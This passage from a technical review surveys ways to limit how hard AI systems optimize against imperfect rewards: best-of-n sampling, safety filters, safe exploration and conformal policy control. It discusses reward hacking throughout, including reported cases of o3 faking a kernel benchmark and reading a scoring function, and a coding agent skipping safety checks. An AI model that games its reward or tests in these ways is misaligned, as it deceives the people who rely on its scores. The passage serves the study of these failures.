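UNIQ scored higher than implicit Q-learning on all nine simulated robot tasks, with an average of 85.2 compared with 81.6. But UNIQ subtracts a second penalty for disagreement, and Upadhyay had to choose the size of that penalty separately for each task. Adding the penalty with a weight of 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on a walking task and from 58.1 to 13.7 on a hopping task.

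The full method's scores on the hopping task also differ between tests. In the main comparison, the method averages 101.6 over three runs, but it scores 59.3 in a later test that uses the first of those runs. The other two runs would have had to average about 123, well above UNIQ's best result on any task. The caption to the main comparison suggests that it reports each run's best score, which would explain the difference. Using best scores would also favor UNIQ, since the other methods' scores come from published reports.

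UNIQ does not use evidence gathered during deployment. The finished agent is more cautious in some situations than in others, but it will stay cautious in a supposedly risky area even if that area turns out to be safe.

*Design from Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) leaves more of the decision until deployment. Its method, DROP, sorts stored attempts into groups by how well they went and learns to imitate each group. It describes each way of behaving by a short list of numbers, and a score model estimates how well each would work in a given situation. During deployment, the agent searches for the highest-scoring behaviour at every step. Liu and colleagues train the score model to give unfamiliar behaviour low scores so that the search does not exploit the model's errors. The agent's behaviour changes from step to step, but training fixes how pessimistic the scores are about unfamiliar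 behaviour. An operator could still adjust how hard the agent optimizes by limiting how far each search may move from the imitated behaviour.

### Choosing optimism or risk appetite as results come in

An agent that will keep learning needs some optimism, since it cannot discover the value of actions it never tries. Hong and colleagues extend their method to learn a high estimate of each action's value as well as a low one. The agent considers only actions whose low estimate is at least a set fraction of the best low estimate, and takes the one with the highest high estimate.

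| Action | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A purely cautious agent would take A, and a purely optimistic one would take C. With the fraction set at 0.8, an action's low estimate must be at least 0.48, so the agent takes B. After further training, this method finished first in four of five Atari games. Its score on Asterix rose from 25.9 to 159.5, while that of conservative Q-learning rose from 18.6 to 52.7.

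Risk appetite is a separate matter, because results can vary even when the agent knows the odds exactly. One way to control it is to judge each action by the average of its worst results. Suppose a drone can take a long route worth 6 or a short route that is worth 10 nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a crash worth −10. The short route has the better average, 8. If the drone considers only the worst fifth of results, the short route is worth 0 and the drone takes the long one. If it considers the worst half, the two routes are equal. A rule could shrink the fraction of results considered when the drone's sensors become less reliable and enlarge it again when they recover.

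An agent can also choose its level of caution by testing several and keeping the one that yields the most reward. This works badly when disasters are rare. Suppose a cautious level yields a reward of 0.60 per episode and a bold one yields 0.65, but the bold level also has a 1% chance per episode of a disaster that subtracts 20. The bold level's true average is then 0.45 per episode. The chance that no disaster has happened, and that the bold level therefore still looks better, is 61% after 50 episodes and 5% after 300.

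All these methods also assume that the reward is correct. They deal with uncertainty about which rewards will follow an action, not with the possibility that the reward is a poor measure of what people want. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower, and the robot would receive exactly the high reward that a bold estimate had predicted. Choosing the level of caution by prediction error, or by the reward received, would therefore make the robot bolder.

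### Why more candidates can give worse answers

In best-of-n sampling, a larger n always raises the expected proxy score, but true value may rise at first and then fall.

Suppose that an answer's true value equals its rank on the proxy, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, except that the top 1% of answers are cheats worth nothing. The average true value of the selected answer is then

[n / (n + 1)] × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

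| n | Average rank on the proxy | Chance of a cheat | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 15% | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 92% | 0.08 |

The early gains come from discarding poor answers. Once most draws contain several good answers, extra candidates mostly add chances of including a cheat. The best n here is 9 or 10. In general, if a fraction c of ordinary answers are cheats of this kind, the best n is about 1/√c, so cheats must be four times rarer to justify doubling the number of candidates. Three hundred trials of the base policy without a cheat would support an n of about 10, and 30,000 would support about 100.

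Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, claim too broadly that any true value with an upper limit changes direction at most once as n grows, whether it first rises or falls. Suppose that answers are good only if their proxy scores rank between the 60th and 80th percentiles or between the 99.8th and 99.99th. The chance of selecting a good one is 30% at n = 3, 5% at n = 20, 77% at n = 1,000 and 37% at n = 10,000. The claim does hold when true value rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases, as in the table. An operator who raises n gradually cannot be sure that this condition holds, so quality may change direction again after its first fall.

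### Finding the right number of candidates

Khalaf and colleagues also provide an algorithm, HedgeTune, that looks for the peak. Designers collect a sample of answers and give each one a trusted score, such as one from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The algorithm then calculates the n at which the average trusted score stops rising. The same sample works for every n, because an answer's rank on the proxy determines how often best-of-n would select it.

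The same calculation can be used to tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, favouring higher-scoring answers by an amount the designers choose. In one test, the proxy ranked 60,000 answers correctly except for the top 5%, where better answers scored lower. With about 50 or more candidates, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring answer. In another set of tests, Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models on preference data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Some of these models consistently favoured worse answers, so the best setting for them was to ignore the proxy and use the base policy.

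Khalaf and colleagues draw the number of candidates at random around a chosen average, so the strength of optimization can vary smoothly rather than in whole-number steps. With an average of 9.5 candidates, no answer becomes more than 9.5 times as likely as under the base policy.

HedgeTune runs once, before deployment, so by itself it produces a well-chosen but fixed setting. An operator could update the setting during deployment by sending a random sample of each week's answers for trusted scoring and repeating the calculation. The size of the sample limits how large an n the operator can justify. At n = 1,000, most selected answers come from the top 0.1% of the proxy's ranking, and a sample of 1,000 answers contains only about one of those.

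A single n may also be wrong for many individual requests. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, warn that it may be impossible to know where over-optimization begins, especially for one prompt at a time. They bound the loss for a given prompt, compared with a better policy that the system is trying to match. With constants and logarithms left out and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

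C / n + ε × √n

C measures how rare the better policy's answers are under the base policy, and ε is the proxy's typical error on ordinary answers. The first term falls as n grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows, because the system has more chances to pick an answer that the proxy overrates. With C = 10, the best n is about 160 when ε is 0.01 and about 740 when ε is 0.001, so a proxy that is ten times as accurate supports only 4.6 times as many candidates.

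### Separating the search from the strength

In best-of-n, the same number controls how much the system searches and how strongly it optimizes. Huang and colleagues separate the two. Their method, inference-time pessimism, aims for a policy in which

π(y) = π₀(y) × (r(y) − λ) / β, or zero if r(y) is below λ

where β is again a penalty weight and λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability grows in proportion to its score above λ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

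The difference is large when cheats score well. In the earlier example where only cheats score, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 raises the rate of cheating from 0.1% to 96%, while the pessimistic method with the same β raises it to 1.1%. The two penalties measure departure from the base policy differently, so equal values of β do not mean equal strength. When scores run from 0 to 1, the pessimistic method cannot make any answer more than 1 + 1/β times as likely as it is under the base policy, the same kind of cap a quantilizer provides.

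Extra candidates only help the system match this policy more closely. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed β, performance never falls below a set floor, no matter how many candidates the system draws. The best β still depends on C and ε, which the designers may not know.

They tested the method on school mathematics problems with the small language model Phi-3-Mini and up to 8,192 candidates per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with the base policy.

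| Reward model | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo, 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Caution prevented a real loss with the weakest reward model but made no clear difference with the two strongest. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. A smaller n might also have avoided the loss with the weakest model. Many of the differences in their wider tests were not statistically significant.

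### Searching behind a safety filter

Operators often put a safety filter in front of the reward model, so that the system picks the highest-scoring answer among those that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* that sampling more candidates can make the filter much less effective. In a simulation, the filter passed 39% of candidates that were safe and 1% that were unsafe, and the reward model made larger errors on the unsafe ones. The share of selected answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192.

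They then drew 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and filtered them with Llama Guard, a safety classifier. A second classifier judged whether the answer selected by a reward model was unsafe. With one candidate per prompt, 9.1% of the selected answers were unsafe. With 256 candidates, the rate rose to 13.4% under the reward model Beaver but fell to 6.8% under another, Skywork. Both reward models were tested with the same candidates, filter and safety judgements, so the difference came entirely from how they ranked the answers.

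This result suggests that weaker optimization is not always safer. Wachi and colleagues also tried a version of Huang and colleagues' pessimistic method, restricted to answers that pass the filter. Its rate of unsafe answers stayed closer to the filter's error rate, which helped with Beaver. With Skywork, 8.7% of its answers were unsafe, more than with ordinary best-of-n, because it made less use of a reward model that happened to favour safe answers. An operator who lowers n in response to evidence of failures could therefore increase the rate of harm. Before changing n, the operator should compare audited failure rates at several values of n with the deployed reward model.

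Even a favourable comparison applies only to the values tested. Skywork's preference for safe answers held with up to 256 candidates, but Wachi and colleagues note that this does not guarantee it will hold with more.

### Reasoning effort is a different quantity

Many language models can spend more or less computation on reasoning before they answer, and some choose the amount themselves. More computation does not always mean stronger optimization. If the pessimistic method draws 8,000 candidates instead of 1,000 with the same β, it uses eight times as much computation, but its optimization strength hardly changes. A model that learned a cheat in training can depart far from the base policy with almost no computation, because it produces the cheat on its first attempt.

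The effect of extra reasoning depends on what the model does with it. If it drafts 16 plans and keeps the one it predicts will score highest, it is doing best-of-16 internally. If it uses the same amount of reasoning to check a single plan against the user's request, it may detect a cheat and drop it. A reader can't tell which of these happened from the length of the written reasoning. As Wang and colleagues explain, training that checks only final answers gives the same reward to a careful derivation and to a guess with invented steps.

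Simply comparing long runs with short ones would also be misleading. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, regardless of effort, and chooses high effort for a tenth of the easy tasks and nine-tenths of the hard ones. With equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it would cheat in 9.1% of its high-effort runs and 1.9% of its low-effort runs, even though effort had no effect on cheating. A fair test would randomly assign effort levels on the same tasks, then compare the results with runs in which the model sets its own effort level.

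The risk is probably greater when the model can see its score and try again. Wachi and colleagues assume that the system draws its candidates independently. They suggest that a search guided by earlier scores could amplify a filter's errors more, but they do not measure this. If so, an operator who wants to limit optimization strength would do better to cap the number of scored attempts than the length of the reasoning. That cap works only if the model cannot predict the score. A model that can read the whole scoring function, as o3 could on some of METR's tasks, can compare plans without running the scorer.

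## Safe exploration: permitting more actions as they prove safe

An agent that learns from its mistakes how cautious to be must be able to survive them. Waiting helps when someone else will supply the missing information, as with the team that might have needed the old files. Often nobody will, and the agent can only find out whether an action is safe by taking it.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple case in which an agent has two actions. Action a earns 1 per round and changes nothing. Action b moves the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever, which Kosoy calls a trap. In a second environment, a and b swap roles, and the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. If it starts with action a with probability p, over T rounds it loses about (1 − p) × T on average in the first environment and p × T in the second. These losses add up to about T whatever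 p is, so no strategy can keep both small.

Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone returns it to its starting point after each attempt. Some work judges the agent only on what it does from its current state onwards. An agent in the trap then scores perfectly, because no action there is better than any other. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed to meet this kind of standard in a wide range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. To avoid traps, an agent needs information it did not get by trial and error.

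### Expanding from a safe starting point

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system but tests only settings it can show to be safe. A setting is safe if its score is at least a threshold, h. The designers supply one or more settings that they already know to be safe, and a smoothness limit, L, which is the most the score can change per unit of distance between settings. SafeOpt then repeats four steps:

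1. It uses all the results so far to calculate a range for each setting's score, with a lower and an upper bound. The ranges come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar settings tend to have similar scores.
2. It certifies a new setting as safe if, for some setting already certified, (lower bound) − L × (distance to the new setting) ≥ h.
3. It lists the certified settings that might be the best, along with those that might extend the safe set if their scores turned out to be high.
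4. It tests the setting on this list with the widest range.

Extending the safe set has to be a goal in its own right. Sui and colleagues also tried a simpler version that always tested the certified setting with the highest upper bound. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set, where testing would have allowed it to certify better ones.

Suppose a robot arm has 11 controller settings, its score must stay at or above 1, and the score changes by at most 1 between neighbouring settings. The true scores, which the algorithm does not know, are:

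| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

The engineers know only that setting 2 is safe. If testing a setting brings its lower bound to within 0.2 of the true score, the search could go as follows:

| Setting tested | Lower bound | Distance it certifies | Newly certified |
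|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | none |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | none |

The algorithm ends up certifying settings 1 to 5 as safe and chooses setting 3, which scores 3.0. Settings 7 to 10 are also safe, and setting 10 scores 4.2, but the unsafe setting 6 lies in between. To certify setting 7 from setting 5, the algorithm would need a lower bound of 3 at setting 5, which more testing can't provide because the true score there is only 1.9. If the engineers had started from setting 9 instead, the algorithm would have found setting 10.

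The example also shows that safety depends on the choice of L. If the engineers had wrongly set L to 0.5, the first test would have certified every setting from 0 to 4, including 0, which is unsafe.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, every test is safe and the algorithm gets within a chosen margin of the best setting it can reach. The proof needs a correct L and an upper limit on the score function's norm, which measures how irregular the function is. It also needs very wide ranges. With a 5% allowance for error, their formula extends each range about 363 standard deviations on either side of the estimate after 100 tests, even if the formula's complexity term is only 1. An operator can narrow the ranges to progress faster, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

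*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adds that it is unclear how to work out the limit on the norm in practice. It proposes a variant, LoSBO, that certifies settings as safe using only L and a limit on measurement error. Engineers can sometimes get L from physics or detailed simulations, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025). They can then tune the ranges freely, because the ranges still guide the search but no longer determine which settings count as safe.

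Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded film ratings and on muscle responses to 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. An ordinary search soon chose unsafe options in both tests, while SafeOpt rarely did. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) builds on SafeOpt to tune the controllers of flying robots, starting from settings known to be safe.

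A later robot-learning method, *GoSafe* (2021), can reach safe settings that are cut off from the starting set. It tries settings it has not certified while monitoring the robot, so that it can intervene before the robot leaves the states known to be recoverable. This works for failures that develop gradually, but there is no time to intervene when an agent deletes a shared file with one command.

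The earlier rule that doubles n in best-of-n sampling after clean audits works like SafeOpt's certification step, and designers know its smoothness limit exactly. If audits show that the failure rate at n = 16 is below a quarter of the risk tolerance, designers can certify every n up to 64, as long as the work stays the same.

### Earning a budget for experiments

SafeOpt requires every test to be safe, whereas *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) allows bad results as long as the total reward stays close to what a familiar option would have earned. Its example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. This is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose.

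If a is the share of revenue that the company can afford to lose, the learner's budget is

(total expected reward so far) − (1 − a) × (default option's average reward) × (number of rounds)

and it must never fall below zero. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, first finds the option with the highest upper bound on its reward. It then works out a lower bound on what the budget would be after trying that option. If this is zero or more, it tries the option. Otherwise, it takes the default.

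Suppose the default earns 0.5 per round and a is 10%. Each default round adds 0.05 to the budget. An untested option might earn nothing, which would take 0.45 from the budget, so one trial requires nine default rounds. With a at 1%, it would require 99. Trials use less of the budget as evidence raises the option's lower bound, and with a at 10%, they use none once that bound passes 0.45.

Wu and colleagues prove that the constraint reduces total reward by an amount roughly proportional to the number of options divided by a, so halving a, the permitted loss, doubles the reduction. The reduction grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They simulated five options, with an average reward of 0.5 for the default, 0.6 for the best option and 0.4 for the rest. With a at 10%, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as the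 same algorithm without the constraint.

A limit on total losses allows the losses to come all at once. After 10,000 default rounds, the budget is 500, enough for 1,111 worthless rounds in a row. An operator who could not tolerate that would also have to cap the budget.

The method also assumes that a trial can lose at most one round's reward, but in an environment with traps, a single trial can lose all future reward. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that an experiment may leave an agent in a state where even the baseline policy does badly, so returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget.

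### Handing the risky step to an adviser

An adviser can show an agent which actions are safe without the agent having to try them. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any step to an adviser and watch the adviser act in its place. In the example with two actions, one delegation is enough, because the adviser takes the safe action and the agent can then rule out the other environment.

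The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the adviser behaves in it. It picks one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. It removes hypotheses that become too improbable.

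Kosoy assumes that the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state. The adviser can otherwise be poor, and the agent can learn to outperform it. If the agent plans over a horizon of about H steps, its total loss compared with the best policy grows like H^(3/4), and the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore multiplies the number of delegations by 10 and reduces the average loss per step to a tenth.

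These rates omit large constants. The agent can consider only a finite number of hypotheses, and the bound on total loss grows faster than that number to the power of 1.5. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, the bound guarantees nothing unless the horizon is at least several million steps with 10 hypotheses, or about 10¹⁹ steps with 1,000. The designer must also choose the horizon in advance.

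### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can consider infinitely many models of the world. The agent selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result among those models.

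Suppose the agent gives three models probabilities of 90%, 7% and 3%. Action A earns 0.9 under the first two and 0 under the third, while action B always earns 0.6. A 95% pessimistic agent keeps only the first two models and takes A. A 98% pessimistic agent keeps all three and takes B. The designer fixes the level of pessimism, but the 98% agent will switch to A if evidence makes the third model improbable enough to exclude.

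Cohen and Hutter's agent lets its mentor act when it judges that the mentor might earn substantially more than the agent's pessimistic estimate of what it could earn itself, or when that estimate is zero whatever the agent does. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, assuming that the agent's models include the true one and that its beliefs about the mentor include the mentor's real policy. They give no rate for either result.

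They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has described the event to it. For any such event, the agent's models include one that matches the true world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Until then, this model makes the same predictions as the true one, so the agent cannot use evidence to tell them apart. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep the zero-reward model, any action that would cause the event has a worst-case reward of zero.

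The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − pessimism) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model, and c is its initial belief in the zero-reward version divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this chance below 1% requires the agent to be 99.99999% pessimistic. If the mentor first acts for long enough to bring w close to 1, 99.999% is enough.

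The protection ends once there is a precedent, even a bad one. Suppose a mentor cheats in one job out of a thousand and the cheat earns a high reward. After the first cheat, the theorem no longer rules out the agent cheating in every job. Quantilizing would still limit how often the agent cheated. In Cohen and Hutter's harmless example, a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice the reward. At any level of pessimism, the agent comes to choose heads more often than the mentor does.

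The agent is an idealized design. Computing its beliefs is infeasible unless the set of models is very simple.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does without this computation by having the agent judge how similar its situation is to ones it has asked a mentor about. A catastrophe here is any irreparable harm. In each round, the agent's action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of staying safe. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's actions.

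They first prove that similarity is not enough by itself. In the worst case, an agent that asks for help at a rate that falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks for help 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 90% of sections, so it is wrong in about 45% of rounds. If a wrong action causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one throughout.

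The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. It predicts what the mentor would do, then finds the past situation most like the current one in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If the two situations are too different, it asks for help. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. Its mistakes are rare, and each carries little risk because it happens in a familiar situation. The total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the planned number of rounds increases.

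Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents whose actions change their later situations, as in Kosoy's trap. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that enters a trap keeps losing for the rest of the run. Over T steps, both the lost reward and the number of requests for help grow roughly like

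T^((2d+1)/(2d+2))

where d is the number of features that describe a situation. The table leaves out constants.

| Features (d) | Share of steps with a request, over a million steps | Steps needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest starting with a set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the agent's need for help, since it would not have to ask about every type of situation.

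Similarity is especially hard to judge for agents that write commands. The commands to delete "./build" and "/build" differ by one character, but the first clears a project's temporary files and the second could remove a folder that other teams use. Plaut and colleagues reply that any measure of similarity that separates such cases will work, and that the agent only needs to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. But their guarantee requires the agent to recognise this perfectly, and they acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem.

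### What experience relaxes

| Method | What relaxes with experience | Main assumptions | Help needed during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | The set of permitted settings | A safe start and a known smoothness limit | None |
| Conservative bandits | The amount of experiment | Every loss is small and recoverable | None |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | The need for help | The adviser avoids traps, and one of a finite list of hypotheses is true | Grows like H^(1/4) |
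| Pessimistic agent | The need for help and the worst cases considered | The true world is among the agent's models | Probability falls to zero at an unknown rate |
| Asking for help | The need for help | A learnable mentor and a reliable measure of similarity | Grows like T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)) |

The methods with a mentor best suit a deployed agent that might do permanent damage, but so far their support is theoretical. SafeOpt has been more practical because a robot controller may have only a few settings, which engineers can measure and compare.

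In all three methods with a mentor, the mentor takes the action. Many deployed agents instead propose a plan and ask a person to approve it, which is a weaker safeguard. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have chosen it. The risk grows as an agent optimizes harder, because it proposes more plans that are unfamiliar to people. A coding agent that is unsure about a change to a payment system should therefore ask an engineer to make it, at least the first few times, rather than to approve the agent's version.

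The methods also differ in how much they rely on the score. If SafeOpt's safety score came from the program that timed o3's fake kernel, the kernel would score very well, and SafeOpt would certify similar tricks as safe. Conservative UCB would add the false reward to its budget and run more experiments. The agent that Plaut and colleagues describe never uses a reward signal, so a faulty score cannot affect it, but it is guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor.

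## Statistical tests for how far to depart from a safe policy

An operator who has run a safe policy for months has thousands of records of what it did and what went wrong. The operator can use these records to estimate how a bolder policy would behave before running it. If the new policy takes an action twice as often as the safe one, each record of that action counts twice. This reweighting gives a fair estimate for a single policy chosen without looking at the records. But operators usually want to use the same records to compare many policies and run the boldest one that looks safe.

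That choice is biased. If 20 versions of a coding agent all fail in 2% of runs, each has a 13% chance of showing no failures in 100 test runs. If the tests are also independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one version shows no failures. An operator who releases that version with a risk tolerance of 1% accepts twice the tolerated risk. This is the optimizer's curse applied to estimates of risk. Reweighting makes the bias worse, because bold policies favour actions that the safe policy seldom took, so the estimates for bold policies depend on a few heavily weighted records.

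### One candidate and one test

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) notes that if each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad policy, testing two policies on the same data can raise the chance of an error to 10%. Its method uses a fifth of the records to choose one candidate policy and tests it once on the rest. The test calculates a lower bound on the candidate's average reward. If the bound is below a baseline set by the user, the program returns "No Solution Found" and the operator keeps the old policy.

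When records are scarce, the program may choose a candidate policy that only fits chance patterns in the data. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues mix the candidate with the initial policy. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, an equal mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. The program picks the proportions by testing each mixture on parts of the data that were not used to choose the candidate.

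On Mountain Car, a standard control problem, a test using a bound with no simplifying assumptions found a safe improvement from 900 recorded attempts, or 400 with mixing. Tests using approximate bounds sometimes needed only 50. Bad policies passed in fewer than 0.6% of cases, below the permitted 5%.

Long tasks are harder because the weights at each step multiply, as the probabilities did when a quantilizer chose each edit separately. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) notes that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with task length.

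The test can also only accept or reject a candidate policy, so it rejects one that fails too often even if a milder version of it would be safe.

### Capping the departure

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the records to choose how far to depart. The operator needs a safe policy, π₀, whose average harm is within the risk tolerance α, and an optimized policy, π₁, which developers may have trained in any way. The method caps how much more likely an action can become, using a number b:

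π_b(y) = min(π₁(y), b × π₀(y)) / ψ

Here ψ is the sum of the capped values over all actions, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A very small b gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

The table shows a coding agent with five ways to speed up a program. Only skipping the safety checks counts as a failure.

| Action | Safe policy | Optimized policy | Ratio | Capped at b = 2 |
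|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the code | 50% | 5% | 0.1 | 8.3% |
| Remove a repeated step | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Store earlier results | 15% | 30% | 2 | 50% |
| Rewrite the slowest part | 4% | 30% | 7.5 | 13.3% |
| Skip the safety checks | 1% | 20% | 20 | 3.3% |

To choose b, the program works upwards through a list of values:

1. It weights each record by π_b(y)/π₀(y), the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one.
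2. It adds an imaginary record with the worst possible harm, B, and the largest weight that any action could have.
3. It calculates the weighted average harm. If this is at most α, it moves on to the next b. Otherwise, it stops and uses the previous one.

With a tolerance of 5%, and records that match the safe policy's probabilities exactly, the calculation gives:

| b | True failure rate | Estimate from 100 records | From 1,000 | From 10,000 |
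|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 8.8% | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

The program chooses b = 1 with 100 records, b = 2 with 1,000 and b = 3 with 10,000. More evidence lets the agent optimize harder because the imaginary failure counts for less.

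The imaginary failure also protects against samples that happen to contain no skipped checks, as about 37% of samples of 100 records do. Ordinary reweighting would then estimate a failure rate of zero for every policy, and the operator might release the optimized policy, which fails 20% of the time. If a record of tidying the code takes the place of the skipped check, the new method stops at b = 3, where the true failure rate is 4.6%.

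### Why the search starts from the cautious end

Like SafeOpt, the method works outwards from what is known to be safe, but it uses existing records and runs no new trials. Working outwards matters because harm does not always rise steadily as a policy becomes bolder. For example, suppose a filter removes doubtful claims from a medical answer containing one false claim, which the model rates 90% likely to be true, and two true claims, which it rates at 80% and 70%. A strict filter set at 85% keeps only the false claim. Loosening the threshold to 65% keeps all three, which lowers the share of false claims from 100% to a third.

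When harm goes up and down like this, a search that starts with the boldest setting can stop at one that looks safe by chance. In simulations, such a search exceeded the tolerance, while a search that started with the most cautious setting and required every earlier setting to pass stayed within it. Prinster and colleagues also used the cautious search to filter medical answers written by GPT-3.5. It kept the share of false claims within the tolerance and retained at least as many true claims as two older methods.

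### Drawing actions from the capped policy

The agent doesn't need to be retrained to follow the capped policy. It can use rejection sampling, which means drawing an action from one policy and accepting it with a certain probability, then drawing again if it is rejected. If the agent draws from the optimized policy, the chance of acceptance is

min(1, b × π₀(y)/π₁(y))

With b = 2, the agent in the example always accepts the first three actions. It accepts a rewrite 27% of the time and a skipped check 10% of the time. Overall, it accepts 60% of draws.

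The system could also draw actions from the safe policy, which is more efficient when b is small. In both cases, it must be able to calculate each policy's probability of producing the action. The operator can change the tolerance without training a new model, but stricter settings usually require more draws from the optimized policy.

### The guarantee

Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm is at most

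α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε measures how sensitive the choice of b is to individual records. It is the average proportional change in b when one record replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the guarantee is 5.95%. A coarse list of values can make ε large. In the example with 1,000 records, replacing one of the ten failures with a record of tidying the code would move the choice from b = 2 to b = 3, a change of 50%.

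The proof assumes that the safe policy is within the tolerance and that harm never exceeds B. It also assumes that both policies give some probability to the same actions and that the kinds of request the agent receives stay the same. If even the smallest b fails the test, the agent uses the safe policy.

The theorem applies to exact weights, which require too much computation once the records come from several earlier policies. The program instead treats those policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest possible weight from a sample of actions. The guarantee does not cover the errors these approximations introduce.

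The guarantee also holds only on average over possible sets of records, so a method that failed 10% of the time in half of its deployments and never in the other half would meet a 5% tolerance. The earlier rule for quantilizers instead kept the failure rate within the tolerance with 95% confidence. With n clean records, that rule allows an action to become up to nα/3 times as likely, while the new method allows about nα. For 3,000 clean records and a tolerance of 1%, the limits are 10 and 30. The new method allows 1.6 more bits of optimization because its guarantee is weaker.

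### How the cap compares with a quantilizer

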